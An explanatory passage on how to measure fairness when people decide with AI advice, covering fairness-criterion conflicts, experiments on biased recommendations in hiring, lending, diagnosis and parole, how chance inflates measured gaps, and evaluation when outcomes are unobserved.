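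Knowing the AI's reliability for each group would improve the officer's decisions, but it would not make them equally accurate for both groups. If she is right on 80% of files in each group when she works alone, she should follow the AI for group A and her own judgment for group B.

| Error rate | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| AI alone | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
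| Officer follows the better judge | 5% | 20% | 15 points |

She is now right on 87.5% of files, more than she or the AI would get right alone. But the gap in error rates between the groups has grown from 0 to 15 points because only group A benefits from the AI. She could close the gap by ignoring good advice about group A, but this would help nobody in group B. The bank would do better to improve the AI for group B or have a second officer check those files.

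Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove a more general result. They assume that the team's error on each kind of case lies between the person's and the AI's. Under this assumption, a team that does better overall than both the person and the AI cannot do better than the person on every kind of case. If it did, the AI would also have to be better than the person on every kind of case, so the team's error would never be lower than the AI's and the team could not do better than the AI overall.

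In one example, the team has a lower average error (0.40) than the person (0.68) or the AI (0.44). But for the kind of case where the person did best, error rises from 0.15 for the person alone to about 0.26 for the team. The difference in error between the best and worst kinds of case also grows slightly, from 0.80 for the person alone to 0.84 for the team.

The assumption doesn't always hold. An officer who can tell which files the AI gets wrong may make fewer errors in every group than either she or the AI would alone. To check for this, the evaluator needs each group's error rate with and without the AI, as well as the gap between groups.

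### Why the criteria conflict

An evaluator can't avoid choosing a measure by requiring every group rate to be equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects them:

False positive rate = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − V) ÷ V) × (1 − false negative rate)

If approval is the positive decision, p is the share of the group that would repay (its base rate) and V is the share of approved applicants who repay. The formula applies to any set of yes-or-no decisions, including a team's.

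In the earlier table of 200 loan decisions, 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. Suppose the bank makes sure that 90% of approved applicants repay in both groups, and that it refuses 10% of the applicants who would repay in both. The false positive rates are then

Group A: (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 0.9 = 40%

Group B: (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 0.9 = 15%

Equalising two of the rates has forced the third 25 points apart.

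This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both groups.

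Both findings can be true because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. Even if the false negative rates had been equal, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. The real difference was larger, partly because the score also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, with three requirements. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. The two groups should have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't. All three requirements can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict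 perfectly.

The loan example shows why. Suppose repayers get an average score of r and defaulters an average score of d, whatever their group. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate:

Group A: 0.8r + 0.2d = 0.8

Group B: 0.6r + 0.4d = 0.6

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.2(r − d) = 0.2, so r − d = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every repayer must get a 1 and every defaulter a 0. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result also applies to scores that people assign, so adding an officer to the AI does not remove the conflict.

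Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) go further in *The Pokémon Theorem* and prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. If the two groups' data differ at all, decisions that meet every criterion on the list will still violate some other criterion, even if the base rates are equal. The violated criterion may be one that nobody cares about, so this is a demanding idea of fairness. But the theorem is a good reason for an evaluator to report which gaps she checked and not to call a team "fair" because it passed those checks.

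Small gaps are easier to achieve than no gaps. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting criteria that cannot all hold exactly. In the earlier loan decisions, too, no gap in error rates or in the share of approved applicants who repay is above 10 points, even though the base rates differ by 20 points. These gaps may still be too large, since qualified applicants in group B are twice as likely to be refused.

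### Which rate to choose

A sensible place to start is the worst thing a wrong decision can do to the decision subject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples:

- For a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most, because a miss means that nobody looks again.
- For detention, equal false positive rates matter most, because a false positive is a person in custody who would not have offended.
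- For a clinical score, calibration within groups matters most if a doctor applies the same threshold to every patient.

Chouldechova notes that a high-risk label can help people as well as harm them, because some risk scores help officials decide who gets support. She considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

*Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that a fairness measure for loans should focus on the error that most hurts the finances of the worst-off group, following the philosopher John Rawls's concern for that group. According to simulation studies it cites, this error is granting a loan that the applicant cannot repay, rather than the more obvious one of refusing someone who would have repaid. An audit that looked only at qualified applicants would miss this harm.

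After choosing the harm, the evaluator has to choose a denominator. In the earlier loan table, the bank approved 5 people in group A who would default and 8 in group B.

| Bad loans as a share of | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5% | 8% |
| Approved applicants | 6% | 14% |
| Applicants who would default | 25% | 20% |

Group B has more bad loans by the first two measures and fewer by the third. The share of all applicants is the most direct measure for comparing how much harm the groups suffer. The false positive rate is better for checking whether the bank gives the same treatment to people in each group who would default.

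Available data also limit the choice. Calculating error rates requires knowing who would have repaid, while comparing approval rates does not. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends checking how far the groups' base rates differ before relying on equal approval rates. If they differ a lot, a bank can equalise approvals only by refusing more qualified people in one group or approving more unqualified people in the other.

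### Differences, ratios and thresholds

The evaluator then has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) describes two common thresholds. One requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, and the other allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. The table applies both thresholds to the qualified applicants in the override example.

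| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI approves | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 0.88 |
| Team approves | 82% | 69% | 13 points | 0.84 |

The AI passes both the ratio and difference tests, but the team passes only the ratio test. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the choice between a difference and a ratio can affect the result. With ratios, it also matters whether the evaluator counts approvals or refusals. The team refuses 18% of qualified applicants in group A and 31% in group B, so those in B are 1.7 times as likely to be refused, which sounds much worse than an approval ratio of 0.84.

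An evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often find one that the team passes. It is better to choose the main measure and threshold in advance, then publish the counts of right and wrong approvals and refusals for each group so that readers can compute other measures.

The people a system affects may want to test its fairness differently than experts do. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to choose fairness measures for a credit-rating system. The participants wanted to check features well beyond those the law protects, chose different measures for different features, and set stricter thresholds than experts usually do. The study is too small to show what applicants in general want, but a bank could ask its own customers the same questions before an audit.

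### Perceived fairness

Many studies of fairness in human-AI decisions ask people whether the AI seems fair instead of measuring gaps in the decisions. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed experiments, mostly from 2018 to 2021, and found that nearly all fairness measures were ratings of perceived fairness. Two papers used the only objective measure, which was bias in people's decisions. Daish and colleagues (2026) report that evaluations of explanations meant to show an AI's fairness still typically measure perceptions rather than the team's decisions.

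Perceived fairness is worth measuring because applicants may not accept a system that seems unfair to them. But it can't replace the group rates, because an officer may sincerely rate the loan system as fair while overturning its rejections more often for group A.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, show how far ratings can depart from equal results. They asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-prediction systems for two races. In one question, a model trained only on data from Race A was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

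- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B

Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 points, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. It was rated significantly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy, but its lead over the system that gave both races the higher accuracy was less certain.

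The researchers relate this to infra-marginality, in which differences between groups' underlying data can produce different error rates even without unfair treatment. Participants also seemed to consider why accuracy differed. When the race with better results also had more training data, participants' ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When that race had less data, participants mostly preferred to keep the difference in accuracy, perhaps because they thought the task was harder for the other race.

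Oddly, people didn't clearly prefer 88% for both races, which would help Race B without hurting Race A. They may have found it unrealistic, or used the separate models' accuracy as a reference point, as Tong and colleagues suggest. Most participants had a technical background, and the researchers kept only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. The participants also judged the systems without using them to make decisions, so the results are weak evidence of whether a team would treat patients fairly.

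### Differences among users

Trust calibration can also differ among groups of users. Suppose three groups of officers use the same loan system.

| | Officers' belief | AI's reliability for them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Second group | 90% | 80% | +10 points |
| Third group | 80% | 70% | +10 points |

The second and third groups overtrust the system equally, but for different reasons. The second group needs better information about the system. The third group would be well calibrated if the system worked as well for them as for the others, so the bank should first try to fix the system.

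There is little evidence on how calibration differs among users, because most studies measure only trust or only reliance. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) examined what makes people trust AI for emotional support, but did not compare that trust with the AI's reliability. Privacy was more strongly linked to trust among women (a coefficient of 0.52) than among men (0.37). If this holds for other systems, better privacy protection would raise women's trust more than men's without making the advice more reliable.

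Expertise may affect reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and people saw only its label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. The groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the difference may come from how they used the advice. They also did not differ significantly when the AI gave its reasoning without highlighting anything.

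Reliance may also differ by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time on average. Bilingual participants relied on such wording less in German than in English, and more in Japanese. Multiplying this reliance rate by a model's rate of overconfidence gives an estimate of how often people would rely on a wrong answer. For GPT-4o, now an old model, the estimate was nearly 10%. This assumes that people rely on confidently worded answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong, so the estimate will be too high for users who are good at telling the difference.

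Other evidence suggests demographic differences are small. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found no significant relationship between reliance on advice and gender, age, education or employment among about 200 people. A sample this small could easily miss modest differences, especially when it is split into many small occupational groups.

Differences among officers can create a gap between groups of applicants even if each officer treats both groups alike. Suppose the AI approves 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, and officers never overturn its approvals. Officers at one branch overturn 50% of its wrong rejections, while those at another, who trust it more, overturn only 20%. The first branch then approves 90% of its qualified applicants and the second 84%. If 80% of group A's qualified applicants go to the first branch and 80%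 of group B's go to the second, the bank approves 88.8% of qualified applicants in group A and 85.2% in group B. An evaluator who sees this gap should compare the groups within each branch before concluding that officers favour group A.

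## Experiments on fairness: what they did and how noise can mislead

Researchers test whether people narrow or widen an AI's gap between groups by giving them the same kinds of cases with no AI, a fair AI or a biased AI, and comparing their decisions.

### Hiring and banking professionals

The European Commission's research centre ran one of the largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

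The applicants were 528 real people who had done two tasks beforehand. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for work. In the other, they received money, invested it at a profit and decided how much to pay back, which stood in for a loan. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "generic" AI, which used the applicants' gender and nationality along with their age, education, income and interview score. The rest had a "fair" AI, which left out gender and nationality. The researchers told people which AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

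To measure fairness, the researchers estimated how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed the chance of being chosen when the other characteristics stayed the same. If a woman had a 54% chance and an otherwise identical man had 50%, the gap would be 4 points in favour of women. The table shows the direction of the bias.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | favoured women | favoured Germans |
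| Fair AI | no clear bias | favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | favoured men | favoured Germans |

Professionals working alone favoured women, so the fair AI removed a bias against men. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and the people who used it ended up favouring men too.

The professionals followed the two AIs about equally, and neither very closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. So a fairly weak influence was enough to reverse the gender bias.

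The result for nationality is an average across two groups. When asked beforehand, Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones. The sample had 708 professionals in Germany and 703 in Italy, so these preferences may partly cancel out. An Italian who applies to a German bank could face a larger bias than this average.

### What this means for Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to prevent or reduce risks to fundamental rights. Systems that screen job applicants or score creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. The professionals in the experiment could override every recommendation, but their decisions still reflected the generic AI's bias.

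EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. It recommends clear guidelines on when to override an AI and continuous monitoring of the decisions people make with one.

The experiment tested oversight with little support, though. Nobody trained the professionals to look for bias, and they never found out how their choices had turned out. In later interviews, participants asked for more guidance on when to override. They also said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what is fair, which training to spot bias would not change.

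The AI Act became law in 2024, and its original timetable applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date, so a bank needs to check which date now applies to its system.

### Biased advice about equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect. In its experiment, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each scenario they read five résumés and picked three candidates to interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student and heritage groups signalled whether they were White, Black, Asian or Hispanic.

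The researchers first asked 40 other people to rate the work histories, then used the ones with the most similar ratings. Because the candidates were about equally qualified, any consistent preference for one race is evidence of bias, even if no one knows who would have been good at the job.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. A neutral version recommended one White and one non-White candidate. A moderately biased version copied the bias of real language models, so for high-status jobs, White candidates got 83.5% of its recommendations when they competed with Black candidates and 61% when they competed with Hispanic ones. A severely biased version recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status ones. The researchers also reversed the moderate and severe biases.

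People chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time, whether or not its bias matched common stereotypes. The 90% figure seems to be how often the favoured group got most of the interviews, so it can't be compared directly with a gap in approval rates.

One likely reason these people followed the AI so much more than the professionals did is that their candidates were so alike. People who have to choose three of five similar résumés may welcome any reason to prefer one, and the AI's recommendation gives them one. The professionals saw applicants with different incomes and interview scores, so they had other reasons to choose. Wilson and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence about choices between similar candidates, but it doesn't show that people would pass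 over a clearly better candidate because an AI told them to.

Some participants took an implicit association test before they started. This timed sorting task, common in workplace bias training, measures how strongly a person associates a race with high or low status. Taking the test first led participants to select up to 13% more candidates who went against the stereotype. Their scores did not predict how they responded to the AI, so the test may have worked mainly as a reminder. Participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor could still be influenced by its bias in some conditions.

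Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough to solve this problem.

### Better diagnoses and a wider gap

An AI can also widen a gap in accuracy, as Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) reported in an early example, *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from images of light and dark skin, with and without an AI's suggestions. The AI made both dermatologists and primary-care doctors more accurate, but it widened the primary-care doctors' gap in accuracy between light and dark skin.

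Whether this counts as less fair depends partly on the measure. Suppose an AI raises doctors' accuracy from 20% to 30% on light skin and from 16% to 24% on dark skin. The difference grows from 4 points to 6, but the ratio stays at 0.8, and patients with dark skin get more accurate diagnoses. An evaluator who reported only the wider gap would leave out this improvement, which matters most to those patients.

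### Explanations that change who benefits

Explaining an AI's advice might help people spot bias that they can't easily see on their own. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this with 600 lay people. Participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI gave its answer, and for two of the three groups it also highlighted the words that had influenced it most.

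One group saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" and "students", and another saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The highlights came from two different models, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so all three groups got identical advice.

The AI's advice followed gender stereotypes. It misclassified three of the four women who were professors as teachers, and three of the four men who were teachers as professors. It made no mistakes about the male professors or the female teachers. The error rates for men and women therefore differed by 75 percentage points for each kind of error.

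| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gender-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gender gap in professors called teachers | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |
| Gender gap in teachers called professors | 19.0 points | wider | narrower |
| Rating of the AI's fairness, from 1 to 5 | not asked | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Reliance shifted with the stereotypes. People who saw gender-related words overrode the AI more often when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. People who saw job-related words corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men, so they left more male teachers labeled as professors. Neither kind of explanation made people better at telling right advice from wrong, and the differences in accuracy were not significant.

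The gap therefore narrowed because people made different mistakes, not fewer. With gender-related words, they mistook fewer female professors for teachers but more male professors. A bank that looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that its officers had learned to catch the AI's errors.

Even without explanations, people's gaps were much smaller than the AI's 75-point gap. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because people who override an AI at random also end up with a smaller gap than the AI's.

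The fairness ratings were an even worse guide to whether people overrode the AI correctly. People who gave the AI the lowest rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%, but the extra overrides were wrong about as often as the others. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw highlighted gender-related words. The advice was the same, so they were reacting to the words.

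Each group had about 200 people, who each judged three or four biographies of each kind. If their decisions were independent, the fall in the gap from 19.3 to 9.7 points would have a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the fall is probably real. But everyone read the same 14 biographies, and the gaps might have been quite different with a different set of women professors.

### When the bias comes through a proxy

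The inputs to the fair AI in the Commission's experiment excluded applicants' gender but included their income, which often differs between men and women. A feature that carries information about a protected feature is called a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice bias that comes through a proxy.

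In the study, 350 people judged loan applications with advice from an AI that was biased against women. For some participants, the AI used gender directly. For the others, it used the applicant's university, and the universities included women's colleges. Each participant judged ten applications, learned that the AI was biased, and then judged ten more. Some participants in the university group also learned which colleges had mostly women students.

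Each set of ten had five women and five men. The AI predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, so its approval rate for women was 0.67 of its rate for men. The researchers computed the same ratio for each participant. The table shows how this ratio changed. Positive numbers mean it moved in women's favour.

| Change in the ratio | AI used gender | AI used university |
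|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Telling people about the bias, without explanations | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Telling people about the bias, with explanations | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| Also telling them which colleges had mostly women, with explanations | | +0.16 |
| Explanations and all this information, compared with neither | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

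Explanations made decisions less fair in both cases. When the AI used gender, the explanations showed this openly, and people rated the AI as much less fair. Yet their approval rate for women was 13 percentage points lower than that of people who saw no explanation. When the AI used the university, explanations did not change the fairness ratings, and the approval rate for women fell by 7 points. Some participants wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", apparently treating the AI's low score as a fact about the school.

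Telling people about the bias reversed this effect but did little more. In the last row, people who got both explanations and warnings about the bias were about as fair as people who got neither.

Even the improvement after the warnings is somewhat uncertain. Everyone got a warning between the two sets of applications, so there was no comparison group to show how much people would have changed through practice alone. The warning also told them that approval rates for women should be at least 80% of those for men, and some may simply have tried to meet that target.

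Explanations also raised accuracy, by 4 points when the AI used gender and 2 points when it used the university. The researchers had built this apparent trade-off between accuracy and fairness into the data. They invented the applicants' genders and made women less likely to have repaid, so anyone who followed the bias would score as more accurate. The study can't show whether real lenders face such a trade-off.

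### A gap that shrinks when people decide more cases

So far, the experiments suggest that explanations are an unreliable way to make decisions fairer. Daish and colleagues reported a more hopeful result from an experiment in which 48 people, half Black and half White, decided whether to grant parole to people with criminal records. Each participant decided alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus a chart of the AI's racial bias, in varying order.

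To remove differences between the groups, the researchers took criminal histories from real court data and copied each one across Black and White men and women, so race did not predict who would reoffend. The simulated AI was right on exactly half of the cases in every group, and the researchers generated the charts of its bias from random numbers. Neither the AI nor the charts could therefore help anyone predict who would reoffend, and participants' accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

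For each participant, the researchers computed the absolute difference between accuracy on Black and on White parole candidates. The average gap fell from 26.6 points when people decided alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the AI and the chart. The fall was statistically significant (p = 0.0002), and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

Participants made 8 decisions on their own, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. With so few cases, chance alone produces large gaps, which shrink as the number of cases grows.

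Suppose a loan officer treats two groups alike and is right on 60% of files from each. If she judges four files per group, she may well get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. She has only a 28% chance of getting the same number right in both.

If p is her accuracy and n is the number of cases per group, the difference between her two scores has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n). On a bell curve, the average distance from zero is about 0.8 standard deviations, so

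Expected absolute gap ≈ 0.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For four cases per group, this is 0.8 × √(0.48 ÷ 4) = 0.28, or 28 points. The formula gives slightly too high a result when there are very few cases, and the exact probabilities give 26.7 points. The table compares the exact figures with the reported gaps. The chance figures are our own calculations, not the paper's.

| | Cases per race | Reported gap | Gap expected from an unbiased person |
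|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 points | 26.7 points |
| With the AI | 8 | 16.7 points | 19.2 points |
| With the AI and the chart | 16 | 11.1 points | 13.7 points |

Participants with no racial bias would have produced almost the same pattern. The reported gap fell by 15.5 points in total, and chance alone would have made it fall by 13. Between the two AI conditions, which were meant to differ only in the chart, it fell by 5.6 points, and chance alone would have made it fall by 5.5.

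A significance test would not prevent this mistake. With 48 unbiased people, the 13-point fall would be nearly four times its standard error, so it would usually be statistically significant. The average gap would indeed have changed, but the cause would be the number of decisions.

The calculation assumes that every case is equally hard and that a person's decisions are independent, which is only roughly true. The two gaps with the AI are about 2.5 points below the chance figures, which could be luck or because these assumptions are slightly wrong. The charts may still have made people fairer, but this comparison can't show it.

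Other measures in the study rest on even fewer cases. The false positive rate counts only people who did not reoffend, and each participant who decided alone saw only two such people of each race. The rate for each race could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If participants had a 50% chance of wrongly denying parole to each of these people, regardless of race, the average gap would be 37.5 points by chance. The reported gap was 39.6.

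Small numbers may also explain an apparent gain in performance. Daish and colleagues report that the share of parole denials that were right rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the chart. But half of the candidates reoffended, so anyone who is right 60% of the time overall must be right on more than half of their denials. The 45% average is therefore odd, but it could arise if the researchers recorded a zero whenever a participant denied nobody.

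### Why the researchers used absolute gaps

Daish and colleagues had good reason to ignore the sign of the gap. If one participant favours White candidates by 20 points and another favours Black candidates by 20, the average signed gap is zero, although both treat people unfairly. The team's pilot studies suggested that opposite biases would hide any improvement. The same thing may have happened with the German and Italian professionals.

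Before the study, they also ran a simulation with synthetic data to check whether the different numbers of decisions would distort the results. They found that the extra variability from the design was not significant. This is hard to reconcile with the table above if the simulation used absolute gaps. A simulation of signed gaps would have shown no problem, because chance makes signed gaps positive as often as negative, so they average to zero however many cases people judge.

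### How to keep chance out of the comparison

The simplest remedy is to give people the same number of cases from each group in every condition. Chance will still produce gaps, but they will be about the same size in each condition, so the number of cases won't explain a difference between conditions. With existing data, the evaluator can randomly draw four cases per race from each person's decisions in the longer conditions, compute the gap, and repeat this many times. If the average gap still falls from one condition to the next, the number of decisions isn't the reason.

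Goyal and colleagues had five women and five men in every set, which makes their conditions fairly comparable but doesn't make the measured gap between women and men accurate. Suppose a participant has a 60% chance of approving any applicant, man or woman. Over many such sets, leaving out the rare ones in which she approves no men, her approval rate for women divided by her rate for men will average about 1.17 rather than 1, because the ratio becomes very large when she happens to approve only one man. An average ratio slightly above 1 is therefore not evidence that people favour women.

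Another remedy is to keep the sign of each person's gap and average the gaps across people. The signed average shows who benefits, as in the Commission's experiment, and chance does not systematically raise or lower it. But with 48 people and four cases per race, its standard error is about 5 points, so the parole study could detect only an average bias of about 10 points or more in the first condition.

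To detect opposite biases as well, the evaluator has to separate real differences between people from chance. For signed gaps,

Observed variance = variance of people's true gaps + 2p(1 − p) ÷ n

Suppose a bank's officers are right 60% of the time and each judges 16 files from group A and 16 from group B. Chance alone would give the gap between an officer's accuracy on the two groups a standard deviation of about 17.3 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 20 points, the true gaps have a standard deviation of √(20² − 17.3²) = 10 points. Some officers then really favour group A and others group B, even if the average gap is zero.

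The published parole results allow a similar check. When people decided alone, the absolute gaps had a mean of 26.6 and a standard deviation of 22.1, so the average squared gap was 26.6² + 22.1², or about 1,196. It would be 1,200 by chance alone. The results therefore show no sign of bias in either direction, but 48 people are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

A multilevel model does this more thoroughly. It estimates every decision from several influences at once:

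- how strict people are on average, and how much stricter or more lenient this person is
- the average difference between the groups, and how far this person departs from it
- how hard this particular case is
- how much the AI or the explanation changes the difference between the groups

The last item answers the main question of a fairness experiment. The model gives less weight to an extreme gap based on four cases than to one based on forty, so it can handle conditions of different lengths. It also accounts for the chance that a result depends on a few unusual cases, which matters when everyone judges the same 14 biographies. Gaudeul and colleagues used a simpler model of this kind, with an effect for each person. To detect biases that run in opposite directions in different people, a model also needs to let each person respond differently to an applicant's gender or nationality.

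These methods can measure the average bias of a group of officers with only a few files from each officer, but measuring one officer's bias takes far more. An unbiased officer with 60% accuracy would have to decide roughly 120 files from each group before the gap expected by chance fell to 5 points.

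## Measuring fairness in real decisions, where many outcomes are never seen

Researchers in a laboratory can use old cases whose outcomes they know, but in real life the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A court can't learn whether a defendant it detained would have committed a crime if released, and a bank can't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a case gets its "label" (the recorded outcome) only after certain decisions.

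Suppose a court decides on 100 defendants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 30 | 50 |
| Released | 70 | 50 |
| Released and re-arrested | 14 | 10 |
| Re-arrest rate among people released | 20% | 20% |
| Share who would be re-arrested if the court released everyone | 14% to 44% | 10% to 60% |
| False positive rate: share detained among people who would not be re-arrested | 0% to 35% | 0% to 56% |

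The court can measure the 20-point gap in detention rates without knowing any outcomes. Comparing approval rates doesn't require outcomes either, so *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets aside equal approval rates and studies fairness measures that need outcomes.

The equal re-arrest rates among released people don't show that the groups are equally risky. In group A, anywhere from none to all of the 30 detained people might have been re-arrested if released, so the group's overall rate lies between 14% and 44%. In group B it lies between 10% and 60%. The data aren't enough to determine which group is riskier or which one suffers more unnecessary detention.

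Re-arrest data also record only what the police noticed. If they patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, group B will look riskier than it is, and none of the methods below corrects this.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

A common approach is to train a model on the people who were released and use it to predict what detained people would have done. If detained defendants in both groups would have been re-arrested at the same 20% rate as released ones, the false positive rates are 30% in group A and 50% in group B. This approach assumes that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the records the model uses, which is false if, for example, the judge detained someone because of a threat described only in a police report the model doesn't use.

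A weaker assumption is that detained people are on average at least as risky as released ones. This raises the lower end of both ranges to 20%, which still leaves 20% to 44% for group A and 20% to 60% for group B. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what researchers can infer from such incomplete data about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and how to account for sampling error.

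A bank can also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approves 100 of them and 70 repay, then about 70% of all such applicants would have repaid, give or take 9 points. The bank is left with 30 bad loans. A court can't reasonably release people it considers dangerous just to collect data, but it can randomise whether the judge sees the AI's advice.

### Showing the advice in a random half of cases

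*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores an arrestee's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The PSA uses age and criminal history but not race or gender, and comes with a recommendation for or against cash bail. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit.

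The published data cover 1,891 first arrests. An arrestee released without cash bail signs a promise to return. Some people who get cash bail pay it and go free, but nobody sees what they would have done if they had been released without bail.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| No cash bail, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| No cash bail, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
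| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to compare errors between the two columns. Let s be the share of all arrestees who would commit no new crime if released without bail. Nobody knows s, but because chance decided who got the PSA, s is the same in both columns apart from sampling error. Bail was unnecessary for the people in this share who nevertheless got it:

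Unnecessary bail without the PSA = s − 52.4%

Unnecessary bail with the PSA = s − 53.1%

Whatever s is, the second figure is 0.7 points lower. The other kind of error, releasing someone who then commits a crime, fell by 1.1 points. The general formula is

Change in errors = change in share released with a new crime − change in share released without one

Before rounding, this is a fall of 1.7 points in all errors. A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise, so the PSA may have made no difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for arrestees' characteristics and used slightly updated data, also found no significant effect.

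The judge's error rate itself remains almost unknown. Without the PSA, it could be anywhere from 23% to 48%, depending on s. Randomisation identifies the difference between the two conditions far more precisely than the error rate in either.

To weigh the two errors differently, evaluators can multiply the second term of the formula by the harm of unnecessary bail relative to that of a missed crime. The version published in *PNAS* in 2025 has a reversed sign in one line of the derivation, but the theorem after it is correct.

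The method needs two assumptions besides random assignment. First, the PSA must affect arrestees' behaviour only through the bail decision. This assumption would fail if the judge also used the PSA to decide who gets monitoring or drug tests. Second, seeing the PSA in one case must not change decisions in another. A judge who sees it in half of all cases may learn to guess it in the rest, which would make its effect look smaller. A bank could reduce this risk by randomising whole branches, though it would need many of them.

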